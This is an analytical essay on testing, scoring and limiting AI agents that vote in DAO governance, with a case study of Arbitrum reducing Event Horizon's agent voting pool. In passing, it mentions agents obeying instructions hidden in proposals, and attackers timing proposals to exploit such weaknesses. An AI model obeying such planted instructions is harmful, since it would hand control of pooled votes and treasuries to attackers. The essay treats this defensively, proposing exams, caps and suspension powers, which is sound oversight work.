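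An agent can be useful even when it is less accurate than the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose forecasts were less accurate than market prices, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. A DAO could test whether averaging its agent's forecasts with those of a good human delegate is more accurate than either alone.

Andrew Hall's political trading agent shows how a capable system can make basic errors. *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes how the agent collected political bets from the website Kalshi, searched a news database, estimated the probability of each outcome and looked for prices that seemed wrong. The best opportunity it found was a bet that Republicans would win both houses of Congress in 2026. The market price implied a 20% chance, but the agent estimated 52.9%, partly because it mistakenly assumed that Republicans had already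 won the election.

The agent also sometimes gave two rival candidates chances that added up to well over 100%. Gorbett and colleagues' check with opposite questions could catch this kind of mistake without waiting for a result. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots also often confuse dates, mistaking open questions for settled ones and making near-certain forecasts. A wrong forecast at 99% adds 0.98 to the total squared error used to calculate the Brier score, as much as about 24 correct forecasts at 80%.

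Hall made money on one bet. The agent predicted that the Trump administration probably wouldn't release more documents about Jeffrey Epstein by December 28, 2025, and three other models debated the question and reached broadly the same conclusion. Hall bought "no" at 50 cents and sold it for over 80, a return of about 60%. He writes that "One trade proves nothing, of course", and he's right, since someone betting at random on even-odds questions would win half the time. He recommends publishing predictions in advance so that people can't pick out the successful ones later.

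### Why it is hard to credit results to a vote

A DAO usually does not learn what a rejected proposal would have achieved. Suppose an agent warns that 20 grants will fail and the DAO rejects 15 of them. Only five are left to test the warnings, and they are probably better than the others, since voters approved them despite the agent's advice. A good agent could therefore look too pessimistic. One remedy is to fund a few small, borderline grants by lottery and compare their results with the forecasts. This would waste some money. The DAO should not use a lottery to decide on code upgrades, and should test them on a private copy of the blockchain instead.

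Many effects also take months to appear. Aave approved the rsETH change about three months before the attack, so a reviewer looking at it after two months would have counted it as a success. The assessor should score each forecast on its stated date but keep recording serious consequences for much longer.

The agent's vote may not have affected the result. If it holds 1% of the voting power and a proposal passes by 80% to 20%, the proposal would have passed without it. Multiplying the proposal's profits by the agent's share of the vote would not measure the agent's judgement, so it makes more sense to score its forecasts than the results of the proposals it supported.

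Forecasts can also influence outcomes. If the agent publicly warns that a team will miss its deadline, the DAO may supervise the team more closely, and the team may finish on time. The assessor could avoid this by keeping the forecasts secret until the deadline, but then members would lose a useful warning.

Token prices are a very noisy overall measure, despite their apparent convenience. Suppose a decision adds 0.5% to a token's value, while everything else moves the price with a standard deviation of 4% a day. If these movements follow a bell curve, the price will still fall on about 45% of the days when the DAO makes such a decision. It is therefore unsurprising that prices in *DAO-AI* were such a poor guide to the agent's judgement.

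### What holders rewarded at MakerDAO

Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?*, used token prices to study whether holders reward good human delegates. They examined 280 yes-or-no polls held from October 2021 to October 2023 at MakerDAO, a lending service that issues the stablecoin DAI. Holders of another token, MKR, vote on MakerDAO's policies.

For each poll, the researchers identified the "pivotal" day, when one side reached half of the expected total vote. They then checked whether MKR rose or fell that day, after adjusting for the wider cryptocurrency market. They classified a proposal as good for the token if "yes" was winning and the price rose, or if "no" was winning and the price fell. A delegate's vote counted as correct if it supported a good proposal or opposed a bad one. In one poll, for example, "yes" took a decisive lead on November 3, 2021, and MKR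 rose by 13.6%, so a yes vote was correct.

By this standard, the 179 delegates were correct only 44% of the time on average. They voted yes 82% of the time, but the researchers classified only 127 of the 280 proposals as good. Voting no on every proposal would have been correct about 55% of the time. It is hard to believe that this would have been better than relying on the delegates' judgement, so the measure is probably very noisy. Charoenwong (2025), in *Discussion of “Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?”*, also questions the 44% figure and adds that MakerDAO's decisions resemble monetary and banking policy more than ordinary corporate governance. An interest rate that keeps DAI worth a dollar could be the right choice even if it lowers the price of MKR.

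The measure seems to contain some information. Delegates who had voted more often on a topic were correct somewhat more often, which would be unlikely if the classifications were pure noise. Fan and colleagues also compared their classifications with the tone of forum discussions and found a modest correlation of 30%.

Fan and colleagues' main finding is that delegates who voted correctly gained more voting power. A one-standard-deviation increase in a delegate's share of correct votes was associated with an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth in delegated tokens over the next 30 days, compared with average growth of about 2%. They conclude that token holders can discern delegates' actions and reward those who act in their interest.

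This is encouraging, but holders may have rewarded delegates for being on the winning side when the price rose, rather than judging the votes themselves. The study controls for differences between delegates and between months, but that doesn't show whether holders rewarded good judgement or luck. A DAO therefore shouldn't expect its holders to notice a competent AI delegate without other evidence.

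### Conditional prediction markets

People can bet on a rejected option even though nobody will see its result. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such bets to make decisions in a system called futarchy. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* explains that people vote on their goals and markets estimate which policies would achieve them.

MetaDAO runs this kind of governance for startups and uses a token's price as the measure of success, according to *Where are all the decision markets*. Traders buy and sell the token in two separate markets, one that counts only if the proposal passes and one that counts only if it fails. After the decision, the system cancels the trades in the market whose condition wasn't met. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a rule under which a proposal passes if the token's average price over time is at least 3% higher in the first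 market than in the second. If the token averages $10.50 in the first market and $10.00 in the second, the difference is 5% and the proposal passes.

A market also provides a demanding baseline for an AI delegate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the agent's Brier score from the market's, so an agent that copies the market always scores zero. If the market's forecast for an event is 60%, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

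They prefer this to measuring an agent's trading profits, which also depend on the size and timing of its bets. They cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which six models traded with real money for 57 days. The models lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on average on Polymarket. Such a large gap between the two platforms would be surprising if profits mainly reflected how well a model forecasts.

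Conditional markets only partly solve the problem of rejected proposals. Once the DAO rejects a proposal, nobody can check whether the price that assumed it would pass was right. The difference between the pass and fail prices may also have a cause other than the proposal. Suppose members vote on an expensive hiring plan and will approve it only if revenue is strong. Traders will expect a higher token price if the plan passes, even if the hiring wastes money, because approval would mean that revenue is strong. This is less of a problem when the market makes the decision, as at MetaDAO, than when it advises voters.

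Most decisions are also too small for a market based on the token price. If a DAO's tokens are worth $50 million in total, wasting a $50,000 grant would reduce their value by about 0.1%, far below the 3% threshold. Blockworks gives the example of changing a DAO's mascot, which traders wouldn't expect to affect the price. A separate market on whether the team will meet its milestone would suit a grant better, but it would need enough traders.

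Prediction markets become more accurate with more bettors, but Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) says that about 90% of trading on Kalshi is sports betting. Few people are likely to research and bet on a grant to a small software team. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* says that MetaDAO tries to help by moving part of each project's trading pool into its decision markets, and that the number of projects using futarchy grew from two to eight that quarter. These markets seem most useful as a second opinion on large decisions, and too weak to settle whether an agent voted well on small ones.

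### How slowly evidence accumulates

Even if everybody agreed which votes were right, it would take a long time to show that an agent was better than a simple rule. Suppose the agent is right on 70% of contested proposals and the rule is known to be right on 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the assessor needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} + 0.84\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.7 - 0.6}\right)^2 \approx 180$$

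independent cases. If 4.6% of proposals are contested, as in *DAO-AI*, the DAO will have to wait for about 3,900 proposals. That is more than the eight DAOs in that study held between them. A DAO that votes on 100 proposals a year would need 39 years, and by then its operator would have replaced the model many times.

Probability forecasts contain more information than votes, but small advantages in accuracy are still hard to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many forecasts an agent must make to show that its Brier score is better than a market's, assuming that the agent's forecasts typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points.

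| Agent's true advantage in Brier score | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.03 | 155 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |

In a simulation, three agents had better information than the market. After about 350 forecasts each, all three were slightly ahead, but none by enough to rule out luck.

Comparing the agent with a human delegate on the same proposals makes better use of limited data. If the agent is right 70% of the time and the human 60%, detecting the difference by testing them on different proposals would take about 356 proposals each. If they voted on the same proposals and disagreed on 20% of them, with only the agent right on 15% and only the human right on 5%, about 155 would be enough. Reviewers would need to judge only the 31 or so on which the two disagreed, because both would get the same score on the rest.

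The agent and the human it is compared with should vote without seeing each other's choices. The assessor should also choose the human before the comparison starts, because an assessor choosing afterwards could easily pick someone who had done badly to make the agent look good.

Several DAOs can get results faster by pooling their records. Ten lending services that use the same agent could collect as many relevant votes in one year as a single service could in ten years. They would need to use the same agent configuration and standard for a correct vote, and keep lending decisions separate from grants. If the agent did well at nine services and badly at the tenth, the tenth should give its own results more weight than the average.

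Pooled votes may not be independent. Ten services that accept the same token as collateral could all lose money when its bridge fails, and an agent that voted for all ten would have made something closer to one mistake than ten. If 180 proposals come in groups of five, and the agent's errors within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the proposals provide as much information as 100 independent ones (180 ÷ 1.8, where 1.8 is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2). The assessor should identify these groups before calculating how certain the result is.

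When the operator changes the agent, the DAO doesn't always have to start scoring from scratch. If the old and new versions make nearly identical forecasts on the same live proposals, the old version's record is still a useful guide to the new version's competence.

### Participation rates and leaderboards

Good evidence of competence takes a long time to collect, so DAOs tend to judge delegates by things they can count immediately. MakerDAO paid its publicly identified delegates up to $12,000 a month, according to Fan and colleagues. The amount depended on how many tokens they managed and on their rates of voting and explaining their votes over the previous 120 days. Delegates who fell below 75% on either rate got nothing, and those above 90% on both avoided any deduction. Neither rate measured the quality of the votes, so an AI delegate that voted at random and published a confident explanation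 each time would also have avoided any deduction.

Regular voting may be informative about a human delegate, because voting every time takes at least some effort. It takes software almost no effort, so an AI agent's perfect attendance shows only that the agent was running.

AI agents can easily raise participation figures, but these figures don't measure how well the agents vote. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that Event Horizon, a project that received voting power from Arbitrum, aimed to attract 2,625 participants but got only 10 to 15 voters per proposal. After the project switched to AI agents, the number rose to between 80 and 90, but the extra voters were programs.

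Ranking delegates by accuracy would be better than ranking them by attendance or delegated tokens, but the top delegate may just be lucky. If MakerDAO's roughly 38 active delegates each voted by coin toss on 20 contested proposals, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one got 15 or more right.

Before acting on a high rank, a DAO should test the leading delegates on new proposals. The leaderboard should show how many forecasts each delegate has made, how their Brier scores compare with the baseline on the same questions, and how uncertain the difference is. For an AI delegate, it should also show which version made the forecasts. Delegates with only a handful of results should have no rank.

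## Setting, reviewing and withdrawing voting power

An agent with a good record on live proposals has no influence until someone delegates votes to it. Before a DAO does so, it needs to decide which test results are good enough and estimate how much harm a mistake could do.

### A separate pass mark for each kind of proposal

Suppose an agent votes correctly on 171 of 180 grants but only 8 of 20 code upgrades. Its overall score is 89.5%, even though it got most of the upgrades wrong. Adding more easy grants to the exam would raise the score further without making the agent any safer. The DAO could reasonably consider it for grants, but should not let it vote on upgrades.

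Some failures, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a proposal or approving a payload the agent could not decode, should keep an agent from voting on a class of proposals whatever its score. Anyone who discovers such a weakness can exploit it repeatedly. The operator should find and fix the cause, and the agent should then have to pass a new set of similar test items.

The exam should allow some misses, because even a good agent will miss a few flaws. If the DAO required an agent to catch all 59 flaws, one that misses only 1% of flaws would fail about 45% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁹). Unlimited retakes would not solve this, since a weak agent would eventually pass by luck. If the DAO can run a longer exam, it could use 93 flawed proposals and allow one miss. An agent that misses 5% of flaws would still pass only about 5% of the time, but the chance of passing for one that misses 1% would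 rise from 55% to 76%. The DAO has to choose the passing rule before it sees any results.

### From shadow voting to a larger vote

An agent that passes can then move through four stages, separately for each class of proposal. It might have a little voting power on grants while its votes on loan limits are still not counted.

| Stage | What the agent does | What it needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
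| Shadow voting | Votes on live proposals without affecting the result | The pass mark for the class, and no critical failure on 30 live proposals |
| Advice | Publishes its findings before people vote | Evidence that reviewers catch more flaws with its advice than without it |
| Small vote | Votes with a fixed number of tokens | Six months without a serious incident, and a new exam |
| Larger vote | Votes with more tokens, still under a cap | Nothing further, but the DAO must renew the delegation every six months |

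These periods are only suggestions. An agent that handles thirty live proposals without a critical failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 10%. The DAO should therefore rely mainly on the exam and use the live stage to find practical faults, such as votes that arrive late.

Advice can also do harm, because members may follow it without checking. The DAO can measure this by giving the same exam items to two groups of reviewers and showing the agent's advice to only one group. If the operator makes a change to the agent that triggers a retest, the agent should return to shadow voting until it passes.

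### Calculating a cap on the agent's votes

A DAO can set the cap by estimating what the agent's mistakes would cost. The expected loss per proposal is

$$E = b \times m \times q \times L$$

where *b* is the proportion of proposals that are flawed, *m* is the chance that the agent approves a flawed one, *q* is the chance that its vote decides the result, and *L* is the loss if a flawed proposal passes.

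For the agent that caught eight of ten planted flaws, a pessimistic value for *m* is 51%, because the bottom of its detection range is 49%. If 2% of proposals are flawed, the agent's vote decides 10% of results, and a flawed proposal costs $2 million, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.51 × 0.10 × $2,000,000, or $2,040 per proposal. If the DAO reduces the agent's voting power until it decides only 1% of results, the expected loss falls to $204.

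These averages, such as $2,040 per proposal, can make the risk look too small because they spread a rare loss of $2 million over many proposals. If the DAO voted on 100 proposals a year, it would have about a 10% chance of losing $2 million at least once with the larger vote, and about a 1% chance with the smaller one. A DAO that owned only $3 million might refuse even the smaller risk.

The DAO can use past votes to help estimate *q*. For each one, the assessor removes any votes the agent cast and checks whether a given number of tokens could have changed the result, either by reversing the majority or by meeting the quorum. If 100,000 tokens could have changed two of the last 200 results, the estimate is 1%. Because this rests on only two cases, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.6%. At 3.6%, the expected loss would rise to about $730.

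Better test results can justify more voting power. If the agent caught 59 flaws out of 59, the DAO could set *m* at 5% instead of 51%. It could then let the agent decide 10% of results at an expected loss of $200, about the same as when the less thoroughly tested agent decides 1%.

The formula assumes that flawed proposals and close votes coincide only by chance. An attacker can wait for a week of low turnout and write a proposal to exploit a known weakness, such as the one Hall found with false endorsements. Both *m* and *q* could then be close to 100%. The DAO should therefore also set a limit that doesn't depend on averages, such as not counting the agent's vote on any proposal that could empty the treasury.

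The cap also has to apply to the combined tokens of agents that tend to fail together. Ten agents with 100,000 tokens each may behave like one agent with a million if they all run on the same model. The total should include tokens lent by private holders as well as those from the treasury.

### How Arbitrum lent Event Horizon seven million votes

In 2025, Arbitrum's DAO had to decide on a cap. In September 2024 it had lent 7 million of its ARB tokens for a year to Event Horizon, the project that later replaced most of its human voters with AI agents. The original purpose was to give people with few tokens more influence. Event Horizon's *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool* describes a shared pool in which anyone could vote after claiming a free pass. The pool cast all its votes for the option most participants chose, so if 15 people took part, eight could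 direct 7 million votes.

The plan had some good safeguards. The DAO still owned the tokens and could recall them, and a committee of five delegates could veto the pool's decision in the 24 hours before the DAO's vote closed. Event Horizon promised to report on turnout twice a year. In a first draft, it had asked for 5 million ARB on condition that it met targets for participation and output. The final version on the forum required reports but set no targets that Event Horizon had to meet to keep the votes.

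Few people voted. Event Horizon (2024) reported an average of 15.2 voters per proposal over five proposals in October, and about 18 in December. By then it was already considering AI agents, and it suggested that 500 bots voting as their owners wished might represent the community better than 20 people voting manually.

By spring 2025, all voting in the pool went through agents. Users spent less than two minutes answering a few questions, and their agents then voted on their behalf until told otherwise. Users could see how their agent planned to vote and could overrule it. Event Horizon's *The mission* reported that participation had risen from about 10 voters to 150 in two weeks.

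Around the same time, somebody manipulated the pool with fake accounts. Event Horizon tightened its checks and offered to abstain on contentious proposals when its votes were likely to decide the result. In theory, this would have reduced *q* almost to zero. But 7 million abstentions could still have helped a proposal reach its quorum, and Event Horizon would have had to predict which votes would be close before everybody had voted.

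### The vote to cut the delegation

One delegate objected in *Event Horizon Updates* that the DAO had approved a plan to empower people, not agents, and asked for a new vote. L2BEAT, another delegate, agreed that the DAO should ratify the change. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, posted in May 2025, offered three options.

| Option | Votes Event Horizon would keep | Main argument for it |
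|---|---|---|
| A | 7 million | The DAO needed active votes to reach its quorum |
| B | 100,000 | The experiment could continue without swinging results |
| C | None | The DAO had never approved AI agents, so they needed a new proposal |

Event Horizon supported holding the vote and let the delegates choose the size. JoJo, a delegate sceptical about AI voting, at first preferred option A. The DAO was struggling to get enough votes, so it was considering a lower quorum. JoJo calculated that removing Event Horizon's votes would cancel out about a quarter of the benefit of lowering it. Brook, in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, replied that 7 million votes had not usually decided whether past constitutional proposals met the quorum. JoJo eventually chose option B (*June 2025 voting*, 2025).

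GFX Labs (2025) also recommended option B because it thought 7 million votes were too many for a "speculative use case" and the DAO could add more if the experiment showed obvious benefits. Another supporter of option B would have preferred to leave 500,000 to 1 million votes, so that Event Horizon would still feel responsible for taking part. Brook, Curia and Kpk chose option C. Curia and Kpk both thought the new plan should go through its own approval process.

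Option B received the most votes. According to an update in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, turnout exceeded 3% of the votable supply, and the group holding the tokens then began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. Dune's *Arbitrum DAO* reports about 320 million ARB delegated in March 2025, so Event Horizon's share fell from about 2.2% to 0.03%.

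The forum record shows that the DAO withdrew almost all the votes in June 2025, about three months before the one-year delegation was due to end. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, a later account, wrongly describes the delegation as expiring around September 2025 after the community declined to renew it, and presents this as evidence that time limits work. A time limit is still useful, but in this case the DAO acted because delegates called a vote early. It is less clear what happened to the remaining 100,000 ARB. Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) lists an Event Horizon poll on an Arbitrum election that ran from late November to early December 2025, but not how many votes the project still had.

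### How little the delegates knew about the agents' votes

Delegates mostly argued about consent, the size of the delegation, turnout and the quorum, but some raised the quality of the agents' decisions. Brook called the approach untested and complained that nobody could see how the agents decided. JoJo had advised teams building similar agents to add more sources of data, so that the result would not be "a simple rubber stamp". A delegate who switched to option B wrote that agents were too easy to fool. These were good reasons to test the agents, but none of them cited a test result or a particular vote that the agents had got wrong. Even delegates who asked for more data wanted turnout on each proposal and a breakdown of voters by size of holding.

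Event Horizon had no better evidence of its agents' accuracy. In its report, it asked whether readers would rather have 10 people voting manually or 10,000 agents voting their owners' preferences with 90% accuracy. It made a similar comparison when announcing the change, using 1,000 agents and 95%. Both percentages were hypothetical. To check accuracy, it planned to ask users about votes afterwards and to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. The second measure would count people who had forgotten about their agents as satisfied. Users also told Event Horizon they had to be overly specific before their agents understood them.

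Event Horizon could have run a basic test with little effort by asking 30 users to vote on ten proposals before seeing their agents' choices, as Hall's students did. This would at least have measured how faithfully the agents represented those users.

Delegates also had no agreed standard to apply. In the discussion of Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, somebody asked what would count as good performance by an AI delegate. One answer was participation, contribution and alignment with Arbitrum's mission, the same as for human delegates. An agent could do well on the first two criteria without detecting a faulty payload.

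L2BEAT based the figure of 100,000 on the voting power of other active delegates, not on the agents' ability. This was reasonable, because a DAO that knows nothing about an agent's competence should assume that the agent could approve any flawed proposal, and reducing its voting power is the easiest way to limit the damage. But the decision left Event Horizon without a clear way to earn the votes back. GFX Labs wanted to see "obvious benefits" first, and nobody had defined them. Another delegate who supported the cut acknowledged that the DAO had not set clear objectives at the start.

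### Who should test the agent and pay for it

Event Horizon chose its own measure of success and reported its own results. It calculated that each of its voters represented about 43,000 ARB, and that this had raised the number of Arbitrum voters with more than 1,000 ARB from about 280 to 430. But most of the new voters were agents, and the tokens came from the DAO's treasury. The pool also voted as a bloc, so a participant on the losing side had about 43,000 votes cast against their wishes. An independent assessor would probably have chosen a different measure, though the arithmetic was not dishonest.

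Others saw the risk of relying on one supplier. A participant in *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* warned that one vendor owning the project would create conflicts of interest, and another asked for a way to audit agents and score their quality. In response to an earlier draft from Event Horizon, a developer from x23.ai suggested lending votes to several providers and comparing their performance over time. x23.ai built governance tools, so it stood to benefit, but the idea is sound. The company closed in September 2025, which is another reason for a DAO to keep its own copies of test results.

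A DAO could reduce these conflicts by choosing the assessor itself and paying the same amount whether the agent passes or fails. Operators could contribute equal fees to a fund that the DAO controls, and the treasury could cover the first exam for small teams that can't afford it. The assessor should have no financial stake in any operator. An operator should be able to correct factual errors in the report, but not delay or prevent its publication.

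The loss calculation also gives a rough upper limit on the value of testing. For an agent that decides 10% of results, lowering *m* from 51% to 5% would reduce the expected loss by $1,840 per proposal, or $184,000 over 100 proposals. The true saving is probably smaller, because 51% is pessimistic. The DAO could also get most of this reduction without paying for tests by cutting the agent's votes, as Arbitrum did. A large exam is therefore worth paying for only if the DAO would benefit from giving the agent more voting power, perhaps because votes often fail to reach quorum.

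### Voting for people or advising them

Some people object to giving an agent any votes. In the discussion of Event Horizon's plan, the delegate cp0x argued that AI is useful for collecting arguments for and against a proposal, but that a person must decide. People make mistakes too, cp0x wrote, but they are responsible for them, and nobody can guarantee an agent will choose what its owner would have chosen.

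In Buterin's 2026 proposal, a personal agent handles its owner's routine votes and is supposed to refer important decisions back to the owner. Event Horizon's users could also overrule their agents, but they had to notice the problem themselves.

An agent that refers only important decisions to its owner would suit a holder who has time for five decisions a year but not for 100. The agent has to recognise which decisions are important, and this can be hard. Compound's Proposal 62 was about reward rates and bug fixes, so an agent could easily have treated it as routine. The DAO can help by publishing conditions that always require a referral, such as any change to code that holds deposits or any payment above a fixed amount. If the owner does not reply in time, the agent should submit no vote.

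If the agent only advises, a person makes every decision, which avoids this problem but saves less time. People may also stop checking advice that is usually right, and someone who accepts every recommendation adds no judgement to the vote, despite being nominally responsible for it. An assessor could test for this by occasionally putting a mistake in the advice during an exam and seeing whether reviewers notice.

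The argument for limiting agents to advice seems strongest for a shared agent that votes for thousands of people, and for any decision the DAO could not reverse. It is weaker for a personal agent that votes with one holder's tokens, especially if that holder would otherwise never vote. If the DAO lets personal agents vote, it should still apply its cap to the combined votes of those that share a model.

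### Ending, suspending and restoring a delegation

A delegation should end on a fixed date unless the DAO votes to renew it. The assessor's report should be available at least two weeks before that vote, and should state whether the agent met the standards the DAO set at the start. If the report is late, the delegation should lapse.

The DAO also needs a way to withdraw voting power before the expiry date. During the Event Horizon debate, one delegate argued that cancelling a decision should require at least the same quorum as approving it. That is fair for ending a programme permanently, but not for an emergency. L2BEAT's timetable allowed a week for discussion and another for voting, and a faulty agent could cast several bad votes in that time.

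A small committee should therefore be able to suspend an agent immediately. It should not be able to use the agent's votes itself, and the suspension should end after 30 days unless the DAO extends it. Recalling the tokens may not be enough. On Arbitrum, an agent that loses them the day after a vote opens may still be able to vote on that proposal, so the committee must also be able to stop the voting account from submitting anything.

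Someone has to remain responsible for this job. The Multisig Support Service, a group that looked after accounts for Arbitrum's DAO, held Event Horizon's tokens and could veto its votes. Event Horizon had promised to give the group 22 hours to do so and to warn it about suspicious results. But in the week of the vote on Event Horizon, the DAO was also voting on whether to close the group, and *[ARBITRUM] Consolidate Idle USDC to the ATMC’s Stablecoin Balance* refers to money that the group transferred as it wound down. A DAO should name a successor before it closes any body with emergency powers, and practise a suspension at least once a year.

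After a suspension, the committee should save the agent's inputs, outputs and memory before the operator changes anything. The assessor can then repeat the vote and work out which part failed. A review should also follow if the agent supported a dangerous proposal that other voters defeated, because the agent's mistake is the same whether or not the proposal passes.

Operators and users need a way to appeal a suspension. Event Horizon planned to freeze groups of agents that looked like fake accounts, publish its reasons and let the owners object on the forum. This was better than freezing them without explanation, but Event Horizon would have been judging complaints about its own decisions. Somebody independent of the operator and the original assessor should hear the appeal within a fixed period, such as 14 days. The agent's votes should stay suspended until then, because a good agent would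 miss only two weeks of voting, while a faulty one could approve a loss that the DAO can't recover.
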